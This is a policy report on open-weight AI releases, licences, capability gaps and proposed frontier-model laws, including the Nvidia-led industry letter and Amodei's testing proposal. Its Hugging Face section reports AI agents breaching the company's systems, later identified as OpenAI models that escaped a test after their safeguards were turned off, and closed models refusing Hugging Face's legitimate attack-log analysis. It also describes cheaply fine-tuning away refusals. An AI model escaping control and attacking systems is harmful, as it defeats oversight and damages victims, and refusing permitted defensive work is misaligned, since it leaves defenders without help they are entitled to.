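# Open-weight AI releases by large companies: their effect on software innovation and how frontier-model laws could change them

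## What an open-weight release is and who makes them

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download, run and change it. Meta, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI have released such models, as have Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. Supporters argue that open release widens access to AI and leads to software that nobody would otherwise have written. Critics argue that no one can take back a model that turns out to be dangerous. Both arguments matter to lawmakers, who have begun to impose duties on the developers of frontier models (roughly, the most capable general-purpose systems) and must decide what duties a company has when it releases such a model's weights.

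### Weights and what a downloader can do with them

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its architecture is the fixed sequence of operations it performs, and its weights, or parameters, are the numbers those operations use. Training adjusts the weights using a very large body of text until the predictions are good. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) treats the weights as the most important component for governance, because anyone who has them can repurpose the model without repeating the training.

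Meta, for example, released Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model for coding and long computer tasks with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are used for each token (the fragment of text a model reads or writes at one step). Anyone can download the weights from Hugging Face, the main public repository for models, or from the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. People without the hardware to run the model can pay to use it through inference hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks AI, which run it on their own servers.

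Customers of a closed model do not receive its weights. They send requests through an API, an interface to a model on someone else's servers, and get answers back. The developer can see the requests, set the price, change the model, and refuse customers.

The most obvious use for a copy of the weights is to run the model privately. Meta tested Muse Spark Open on two linked Apple desktop computers with about a terabyte of memory between them, a setup that can keep code and documents on the owner's machines. The model's 816 billion parameters would not fit in that memory at two bytes each, a common format, because they would take up about 1.6 terabytes. At one byte each, they take up about 0.8 terabytes. This kind of compression, storing weights at lower precision, usually reduces accuracy somewhat but lets a model run on much cheaper machines.

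Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance to teach it a company's file formats or a hospital's vocabulary. Some closed developers sell a version of this through their APIs, but they decide what training to accept and keep the resulting weights. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced tools for training Muse Spark Open through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scores on its own attempts. Users with the weights can also fine-tune a model to remove its trained refusals at little cost, and Özcan and colleagues point to research in which well-meaning users weakened them by accident.

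Anyone who has the weights can also merge models, typically by averaging the weights of two fine-tuned versions of the same original. A fine-tuned, merged or compressed copy is called a derivative model. Its maker can publish it too, so a popular release soon has derivatives that the original developer has never examined.

Distillation trains one model on another model's answers to a large number of questions, so it does not require access to the other model's weights. Companies do this with their own models. Google, for example, distils its open Gemma models from its closed Gemini, according to *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an overview by the software analyst firm RedMonk. Distilling a competitor's model usually breaks that competitor's terms of service. US companies have accused Chinese laboratories of doing this, though RedMonk considers the accusations unsubstantiated so far.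 Distillation matters for the law because keeping weights secret does not fully prevent a model's abilities from spreading.

### Open weights, open source and licences

Someone who downloads a model's weights cannot see from them how the model was trained. When OpenAI released two models in 2025, it kept the training data and methods behind its most advanced systems secret (Fortune, 2025). Without training data and methods, outsiders can alter a finished model but cannot rebuild it or directly check what it was trained on.

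Open-weight AI differs from open-source AI in what is released with the weights. Reuters' *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months* (2025) says that open-source models also come with the complete source code, the training data and the methods. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has written a definition for AI that requires code and information about the data as well as weights. Its article *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* objects that when only the weights are released, "upstream development decisions become the defaults downstream". Companies and journalists often use "open source" for both kinds of release, which overstates how much most releases disclose.

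Open-source licences must also let users use the work for any purpose, and many open-weight licences do not. Apache 2.0, a standard software licence, permits nearly any use, including commercial use. NVIDIA's own agreement (NVIDIA, 2026) lets users sell products built on its models, distribute derivatives and keep whatever the models produce. Meta's terms for Muse Spark Open are more restrictive. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, reports that developers can adapt the model or ship it inside their own software for free. A company that sells it as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue passes $20 million over twelve months. Products must carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, and Meta forbids military and critical infrastructure uses.

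It is unclear how much such prohibitions achieve. RedMonk notes that courts have not settled whether copyright covers weights at all. If it doesn't, a licence that rests on copyright fails. Detecting violations is a separate problem. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users had adopted Meta's earlier models even though the licence prohibited it. A licence works best against an identifiable company with revenue, such as a large inference host, and poorly against someone running a private copy.

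### The companies and their releases

AI developers were publishing model weights before there was a market for chatbots. OpenAI released the weights of GPT-1 in 2018. The next year it withheld the weights of GPT-2, citing worries that included spam and offensive output, then published them nine months later. It did not release the weights of GPT-3, which came out in 2020.

Meta became the best-known open developer with its Llama models, starting in 2023. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, recalls that when people compared open models with the closed frontier, the open models were almost always Llamas. Meta then became less open. According to RedMonk, the wait between announcing a model and releasing its weights grew from nothing for early Llama models to 96 days for Llama 3.1, and Meta never released the weights of Behemoth, a later and larger model. In April 2026 Meta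 introduced Muse Spark as a closed model. *Life After Llama* recorded this change of strategy at the time.

The change lasted about four months. On 10 August Meta released Muse Glimmer, which Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes as a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse for use on local machines. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, the programmer Willison (2026) considers its Apache 2.0 licence a clear improvement on the old Llama licences. The same month, Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model. Meta did so in October, after extra safety training to make up for the lack of the protections built into its own services. Three days earlier, it had introduced two more capable models through its API (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open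 weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Meta wants to keep Muse Wonder proprietary. In late 2026, Meta's open-weight models are therefore one step behind its most capable ones.

*The Re-Opening of OpenAI* points out that the gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, were OpenAI's first open weights since GPT-2. Earlier that year, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on openness. OpenAI still keeps its main models closed, and offers the GPT-6 models of autumn 2026 through ChatGPT and its API. Google also keeps its Gemini models closed, but releases small open Gemma models on a steadier schedule. Microsoft has published the weights of its small Phi models, while the MAI models it shipped in April 2026 are proprietary. Nvidia, which earns its money from chips, publishes the weights of its Nemotron family.

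China's leading laboratories release the weights of models close to their best. DeepSeek released the weights of a strong model on Christmas Day 2024, and within five weeks Nvidia had temporarily lost more than half a trillion dollars of market value. Alibaba's Qwen models, Moonshot's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM have since taken most of the top places among open models. Most of the details below come from Riley, RedMonk, *The Re-Opening of OpenAI* and the investor Tunguz. Thinking Machines is an American start-up.

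| Company | Model | Announced | Parameters | Licence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | Moonshot's own, stricter than for its K2 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8-Max | July 2026 | 2.4 trillion | Restricts commercial use (a 27-billion version has Apache 2.0) |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling | July 2026 | 975 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Meta | Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | 816 billion | Meta's own, with the limits described above |
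| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 117 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Google | Gemma 4 | April 2026 | 31 billion | Apache 2.0 |

The two largest models in the table are Chinese and carry restrictive licences, so Chinese models are not always as freely usable as the public debate sometimes suggests. Chinese and American developers differ more consistently in how quickly they release weights. RedMonk finds that Chinese developers typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, while American developers have often taken 100 days or more. It attributes the longer waits mainly to commercial motives.

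### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in months, by how long ago the best closed model first scored what the best open model scores now. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the gap averaged four months in early 2026 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. In points, the gap was about the same as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated a gap of three months. Open models are improving quickly, but on this index they are not obviously catching up.

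Open models lag further behind closed ones in some fields. In cyber capabilities, the top open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to an October 2026 finding listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The UK government's AI Security Institute had found a cyber gap of four to seven months in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

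In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) objects that a single number doesn't show which abilities open models have matched. In RedMonk's comparison, for example, Kimi K3 was about level with Anthropic's closed model Opus 4.8 on one composite index but trailed it by roughly 12% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on repairing real software. Open models also differ from one another. In Meta's own results, Muse Spark Open beat every rival listed at choosing and using software tools but lost to three Chinese models on a coding test, where it scored 76.4 and K3 scored 85.

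The four-month average is also from May, before Kimi K3 or GPT-6 came out, and it covers only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model to the public because of the hacking it might enable. Open models are probably further behind if the comparison includes models that closed laboratories have built but not released.

### Obligations before release and liability after harm

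The law can act on a release through obligations and through liability. An obligation is a duty that a statute places on a developer in advance, such as testing a model, publishing a safety plan or reporting incidents. It applies whether or not anyone gets hurt, and a regulator enforces it, usually with fines. Liability comes after an injury, when the injured person sues. In an ordinary negligence claim, that person must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that the failure caused the harm. The prospect of paying damages is supposed to make developers careful beforehand.

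With a closed model, the developer keeps control after launch. It can watch for misuse, close an account, patch the model or withdraw it, and a law can require any of these. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models "come with no undo button". An order to withdraw such a model can remove it from the developer's own download page but has little effect on copies already in circulation. To be effective, obligations therefore have to apply almost entirely before release. Because developers can hardly monitor open models in use, the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI steers them towards safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to those who build on the model. Much then depends on what the developer completes before release. Meta stated that Muse Spark Open met the release thresholds of its own safety framework, but it published the weights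 before the full evaluation report.

Liability is also hard to assign, because the person who did the harm may have used a copy that one stranger fine-tuned and another merged with a different model, and the original developer has no record of any of this. A claimant has to trace the injury back to the first release, and a court has to decide whether the later changes break the chain of causation. These obstacles could leave open-weight developers less exposed to liability than their closed competitors, but they could also be more exposed, since copies stay in use for years and a corrected version protects only those who install it. Which effect is larger depends on how courts treat modification by others.

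How far a release can be recalled also depends on the model's size. Very few people can run a model as large as Kimi K3 on their own machines, so most of its users rely on inference hosts, companies that a court or regulator can find. An order against those hosts would cut off most practical access to the model, even though the file would stay in circulation. Such an order would have almost no effect on a model like Muse Glimmer, which Meta designed to run on users' own computers.

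## The case for leaving open-weight releases unrestricted

Nvidia's three-page letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July, asks US policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. It is the fullest recent statement of the view that governments should not restrict these releases, and more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August 2026.

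### What prompted the letter

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. In independent rankings, K3 placed third on one general index, second on another and first on a leaderboard for building web pages (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). Moonshot said that K3 trailed the strongest closed models, and British and American government testers found it well behind other frontier models in cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). But it cost much less than comparable models, and American companies were already turning to Chinese models to save money.

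On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that K3 had revived efforts inside the US government to restrict models like it. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have required Americans to get a licence to access their technology. It had also drafted supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models. The White House had considered an order that would have let US companies host these models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials wary of regulation stopped all these plans, but some of them had since left.

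The administration also accused Moonshot of theft. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, alleged that Moonshot had built K3 through covert, large-scale distillation of an American model, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* records that China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation. Dean Ball, who leads strategic futures at OpenAI, doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance.

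Kratsios defended open models and ordinary distillation in the same statement, so the White House was considering action against Chinese companies, not proposing to restrict open weights in general. The signatories defend open weights wherever they come from, and Shepard (2026) points out in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that they never mention China or Moonshot. Some defended Chinese models more directly elsewhere. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026) that American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use them. Michele Catasta, president of the coding-tool company Replit, told Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, that a ban would "create an awful precedent".

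### Access, competition and control

The signatories compare open-weight AI to open-source software, whose pioneers in the 1980s rejected the belief that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code. The code those pioneers shared now supports most of the internet. The signatories think the United States faces a similar choice over AI, and that its leadership depends more on how widely AI spreads through the economy than on who has the best model. The comparison is imperfect because programmers can read source code and rebuild the program from it, but nobody can read billions of weights that way, and most open-weight developers withhold the data needed to rebuild the model.

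Access is the first benefit they claim. Few start-ups, universities or public bodies can afford to train a capable model, but open weights let them adapt a finished one instead of having to buy what closed developers sell. The signatories also expect organisations to save money by using small specialised models for routine work and paying "frontier-model prices" only for hard problems. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, has a broader goal. He said on a panel described in Nvidia's *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary* that he wants open models to be "the basis for building all the AI software in the world".

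Supporters argue that open weights increase competition because more companies can sell access to the same model. Only the developer or a host it has licensed can offer a closed model, while any inference host with enough chips can offer an open one if the licence allows it. Hosts therefore compete on price and speed, and software companies can switch between them. The signatories expect this competition to extend to chips, cloud services and applications. Catasta expects Chinese models to "apply some price pressure" on an industry where every company is spending heavily on AI. The effect is weaker when a licence limits hosting, as Meta's does for larger companies.

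Their third argument is that customers get more control. An organisation that runs its own copy keeps its data in-house, decides when to change models and keeps whatever improvements it makes. An episode from June 2026 illustrates the value of this control. Forlini reports that the Trump administration, citing security concerns, effectively forced Anthropic to take its closed models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. Businesses that had built on those models had no copy to fall back on, as they would have had with downloaded weights. However, this control also makes a dangerous open model hard to recall, because customers can keep running the copies they have.

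### Risks, security and outside scrutiny

The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They accept that a developer loses control of the weights after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that prohibition would make defence harder. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability to detect attacks, simulate them and respond. When many teams have such a model, more of them can find and fix weaknesses in the software everyone uses.

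Supporters of unrestricted releases also dispute that closed models are safer by default. A closed model can be stolen or misused, or can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and if much of the economy depends on a few of these models, one failure affects many users. Open weights let independent researchers look for problems by running any test they like without the developer's permission, examining the model's internal calculations, and retraining it to see whether its safeguards hold.

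This is a good argument that openness helps people find flaws, but a weaker one that it helps fix them. A company running faulty open-source software usually wants the corrected version, because the fault endangers the company itself, but someone who wants a model to help with an attack has no reason to replace it with a safer one. Outside scrutiny of a released model can therefore improve the next model and warn potential victims, but it does not remove the danger from copies already in use.

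Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, published three days after the letter, goes further on security. The alliance's founders, who include SpaceXAI and Thinking Machines, want regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, joined them and made a similar case in its *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026).

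### Hugging Face's use of an open model

The best example supporting the security argument is a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) describes how the attackers planted a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines, then stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. AI agents carried out the whole attack, in many thousands of actions.

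Hugging Face needed AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what the agents had done. It first tried leading closed models through their APIs, but the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a company investigating an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China's Z.ai, on its own servers. The team used it to reconstruct the timeline, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys in hours, rather than the days this would usually take. The log and the credentials in it never left the company's systems. Hugging Face later named Anthropic's Opus and Fable as the models that had refused much of the work, Fortune (2026) reports.

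This is an example of an open model doing something that the available closed models would not do. It is also a single case, reported by Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models and which signed the letter eight days later. The company says the experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack.

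Closed developers could solve part of the problem by loosening restrictions for trusted defenders. Anthropic and OpenAI already do this for selected security firms and researchers, through the Glasswing and Daybreak programmes. Wider access of this kind might have prevented the refusals Hugging Face met, but the company would still have had to send its logs to an outside provider.

The attackers turned out to be OpenAI's own closed models, which had escaped from a test in which OpenAI had turned off their safeguards. The incident supports the signatories' claim that closed models can fail badly. It also shows what a strong model can do without safeguards, which users can cheaply remove from an open model. Uren, who opposes a ban on foreign open models, expects them to be capable of similar attacks soon. One company's successful investigation doesn't establish whether open release helps defenders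 more than attackers overall.

### What the signatories ask for

Most of the letter's requests are for support. The signatories want the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, and to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods. They ask it to deal with unlawful copying of closed models through targeted laws and contracts, without restricting ordinary distillation. They also ask it not to restrict open models prematurely, because this could stifle competition or drive innovation overseas.

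The letter's signatories don't define a premature restriction. They argue against prohibition, which is easier because many people who want stricter rules also oppose a ban. A law that required developers to test a model and publish a safety plan before releasing it would not prohibit anything. The signatories' request for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" is one clue to how they would see such a law. Read strictly, that request is hard to reconcile with their concession that developers lose control of released weights, because by the time a model has demonstrably caused harm, its developer can no longer withdraw it. A defender of the letter could reply that open models trail closed ones by some months, so the most serious harms should appear first in closed models. That lag would offer some protection, but not much if it is only four months or if nobody notices the harm in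 time.

The warning about innovation moving overseas depends on other countries continuing to release strong models, and China may not. Uren cites reports that Beijing is considering export controls on new open-weight models, and thinks it will become less comfortable with such releases as the models get more dangerous. If the United States and China both restricted releases, American developers would lose less from American rules, but users everywhere would have fewer models to build on.

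### The signatories and their interests

*Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) credits Microsoft with organising the letter. The 25 original signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir and Hugging Face, along with investors, security firms and developers of open models. According to *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), none of the signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. That is doubtful for Meta, whose Muse Spark was still closed at the time.

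OpenAI and Google, which mostly sell closed models, joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Microsoft's page for the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), later also listed Amazon and SpaceX, inference hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks AI, and companies better known as users of AI, such as Uber and Spotify. Anthropic did not sign, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposes a ban. He disputes that broad access necessarily favours defenders.

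Most of the leading signatories would gain commercially from what they recommend:

| Signatory | Its interest in open models |
| --- | --- |
| Nvidia | More models in more places means more customers for its chips |
| Microsoft | It can rent out computing power for open models and depend less on OpenAI, in which it is the largest shareholder |
| Meta | Free models reduce what closed rivals can charge |
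| Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator | The start-ups they fund can build products without paying to train a model |
| Replit | It builds its product on other companies' models, so cheaper ones cut its costs |

Nvidia has the clearest interest in open-weight models. Google and Amazon design some of their own AI chips, and the large closed laboratories are trying to rely less on Nvidia's. Open models often run in company data centres and on smaller clouds, whose owners have no chips of their own to use instead of Nvidia's. Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models, according to *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The article also describes the motives of Microsoft, Meta and the investors.

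OpenAI's signature is harder to explain by revenue, since cheap open models compete with what it sells. Forlini suggests that, a month after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI may fear a government that decides which models companies can offer. Anthropic's refusal to sign also fits its business, because it sells only closed models. These possible motives don't make either side wrong, but the letter cites no studies or usage figures, so its economic claims need support from other sources.

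### Claims that evidence can test

Open releases widen the use of AI if they reach people whom closed models had not reached because of price, location or rules about private data, or if existing users do much more with AI once prices fall. A large number of downloads is not enough to show either. Huang said in early 2026 that open models produced a quarter of all AI-generated tokens, but part of that volume comes from companies that already used AI and switched from a closed model to save money.

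To show that releases cause new software, a researcher has to estimate what developers would have built without them. Many products built on an open model would work about as well on a closed one. The most likely exceptions are products that have to run offline, that handle data that can't leave the site, or that need changes to the model that no API allows. But an older or weaker open model might have been enough even for these, and then the latest release made little difference.

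The prediction that regulation would shrink the supply of open models has support outside the industry. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that domestic rules penalising open-weight systems would favour closed ones and cede leadership in open models to other countries. Even a rule that applies equally to both could have this effect, because a closed developer can recover the cost of complying from sales, while an open model may earn its developer nothing directly. If the prediction is right, companies will withhold or delay weights after such a law takes effect, or release only models too small for it to cover. Researchers would have to separate the law's effect from that of commercial decisions, since Meta, for example, has closed and reopened its best models within a single year.

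## The case for testing every sufficiently capable model, open or closed

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agrees with much of the industry letter but wants governments to require safety tests before developers release any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He explained his position in a post that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, after critics accused the company of wanting to ban open weights. On this view, a developer's duties should depend on what its model can do, and publishing the weights matters because it makes a dangerous ability harder to contain.

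### Amodei's proposal

Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" because they are useful to businesses and researchers and cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them. He opposes barring American companies from using Chinese models. He argues that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping people planning attacks, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

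He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military dominance or repression. Publishing the weights does not affect that danger, and he would address it with tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on large-scale distillation. He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models may have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He proposes mandatory tests before release to address these dangers. He welcomes industry proposals to exempt less capable models entirely, such as those built by start-ups and universities.

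Amodei wants the tests to establish how much riskier open models are, rather than have lawmakers assume an answer. In biology, though, he fears wide access would help attackers more than defenders. A capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even if everything went well.

Some researchers outside the AI companies hold similar views. Özcan and colleagues at a Brussels think tank want developers to release models only as openly as they can show is safe. Most models could stay freely available. Those that cross a danger threshold but have clear scientific value would be limited to vetted researchers, or to controlled environments where people can use them without copying their weights. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes testing all models and basing access to the American market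 on the results. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biological tasks, recommends similar graded access for some of the abilities it measures.

### Why a release is irreversible

Trained refusals are the only safeguards used by closed developers that also come with downloaded weights, and users can often reverse them easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute. Not every attacker needs the skill to do this, because one professional team can publish an unprotected copy for anyone to download, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

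The developer also can't monitor private copies, so misuse may be discovered only through the damage it does, and it can't withdraw them if someone later discovers a dangerous ability. A developer can therefore correct a mistaken decision to withhold weights, but not a mistaken decision to publish them. When the danger is serious and uncertain, that is a reason to wait for more information, though not forever. Waiting also deprives users of the model in the meantime.

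Because an open-weight release can't be undone, it is more important to know what the model can do before anyone downloads it. Irreversibility alone doesn't make a release dangerous, since permanent access to a harmless model harms nobody. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed one. They also think testers should judge an open model by the most a well-resourced attacker could make it do, not by how it behaves as released.

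Z.ai, itself an open-weight developer, worked with the safety organisation Concordia AI to write a framework that sorts models into green for full release, yellow for staged or restricted release, and red for suspended release. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested it first, then Z.ai widened access through an API, and it released the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete.

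### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the danger a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. If a model gives attackers only what they could get from a search engine or another open model, its marginal risk is small even if its answers look alarming. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the baseline, which is the set of tools testers compare the model with.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested it this way in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They made the model as capable as they could in biology and hacking, imitating a skilled attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing. The modified model scored below OpenAI's closed o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and o3 was below the level OpenAI classed as high risk. On outside biology tests, the modified model was about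 level with o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1, an open model. It completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI concluded that release would add little danger and published the weights.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to gpt-oss, because the team did not modify the rival open models the same way and so probably underestimated them. A model that adds little marginal risk can also still be highly capable. On one test of practical biological knowledge, gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's leading closed model, and the best models came within five points of estimated expert performance, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

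Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small steps could add up to a dangerous level without any single release standing out. If each of ten models scores four points above the last, together they raise the level by 40 points. Each release becomes part of the next one's baseline. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) finds that a Meta coding model does no better than gpt-oss-120b and two other open models on chemical and biological tests. That is reassuring about Meta's model, but a developer who looks only at marginal risk will accept whatever level earlier releases have reached.

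### What government testers found

Government evaluations of hacking ability show how much the choice of baseline matters. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out four days before Moonshot was due to publish K3's weights. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is AISI's American counterpart. The table compares K3's results with AISI's results for the open models before and after it.

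| Open model | Released | Compared with other open models | Compared with closed models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | The most capable at hacking when tested | Level with models released 4 to 7 months earlier |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Reached step 17 of a 32-step attack, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 | The best US models reached step 28.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 (weights in November) | The first at its level | Completed 3 of 10 attacks on a new test network, against 2 of 10 for Anthropic's Mythos 5 |

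K3 was weaker than the best closed models. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. But K3 was clearly better than other open models. It scored 32% to GLM-5.2's 24%, and it completed the whole 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. The comparison with open models is more relevant for an attacker who can't get a closed model without its safeguards.

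K3.1 Pro is a stronger example. A year earlier, CAISI had judged Moonshot's K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on an existing DeepSeek model. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds that the gap between open and closed models, measured in months, has broadly held, but that openly available models have become much better at hacking. Anyone could now download an ability that had previously been available only under a closed developer's controls. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that the model refused none of the tests and that each successful attack cost about $42.

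The simulated networks had no human defenders and neither model completed the hardest one, so these results don't show that K3.1 Pro could break into a well-defended company. The difference between three successes and two in ten attempts is also too small to rank the models. AISI concludes that the months between a closed model and its open equivalent give defenders time to prepare. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

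The evidence on biological attacks is less direct, because researchers have to rely on written tests and harmless laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a frontier model that scored 43.8% on laboratory troubleshooting, compared with 22.1% for experts, but cautions that such benchmarks have limits. In a 2025 laboratory trial, AI models did not make novices more successful. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had often given them wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave better advice, so the trial is less reassuring about current models than it first appeared. Amodei's fear about biology is still largely a forecast, with less experimental support than his concern about hacking.

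### Whether a neutral test would work as a ban

Suppose testers find that a model can attack real networks without help. A closed developer can still release it behind filters, monitoring and identity checks, and argue that few attackers will get through. An open developer can't rely on these safeguards, so it has to make the model less capable or withhold the weights. Above a certain level of ability, then, only the closed developer is likely to pass the same test. Programming and hacking skills overlap heavily, so open models near the frontier might all fail the test eventually.

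Özcan and colleagues accept that some models could become too capable for any safe form of open release. They think keeping such models closed may be the safest course, even though most of the world would then have no access to them.

The charge is weaker for models below that level. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss passed a demanding worst-case test, although OpenAI set the test itself. Some safeguards may also survive release. Tse and colleagues consider removing hazardous material from training data one of the most durable defences, because users can't easily restore knowledge the model never learned. Amodei mentions research on modular training by Anthropic and AE Studio. OpenAI tried a milder measure, roughly halving several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, but the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that reduction. It is also harder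 to see what a developer could remove to prevent hacking without making the model worse at programming.

A model that fails a test need not stay closed permanently. In Tse and colleagues' framework, the threshold depends partly on society's resilience, so the same model could become safe to release once defenders have repaired the software it can attack. A law built on this idea would delay the most capable open models by months or years. It would have to specify who decides when the delay ends, or the critics who call it a ban would be right.

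### Costs and thresholds

The British law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) observes that a rich laboratory can absorb the cost of testing more easily than a small open-source team. It calls an exemption for less capable models "the right structure", but says AI laboratories should not set the threshold alone. Costs would still differ above the threshold, because an open developer has to test what attackers could turn its model into as well as how the model behaves normally.

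The threshold for testing is hard to define. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Amodei proposed in June mandatory outside audits for models trained with more than a set amount of computing. That amount is easy to measure before release, but he wrote in his July post that distillation takes far less computing than training from scratch. A strong distilled model could therefore fall below a compute threshold that a weaker model trained from scratch exceeds. A threshold based on ability avoids this problem, but regulators would need at least a quick screening test to identify which models require the full test.

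David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, objects to any such agency. Fortune (2026) reports that he calls it "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicts that it would create long queues and handicap America against China. The British and American testers published a preliminary assessment of K3, covering only hacking, a week after its launch. This suggests that a first check need not take long, but it is weak evidence of how long a full test would take.

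### Anthropic's interests and Masnick's criticism

Stricter rules for open models could help Anthropic's closed-model business. Axios made this point about both OpenAI and Anthropic in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), a few days before OpenAI signed the industry letter. Sacks has accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business model, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

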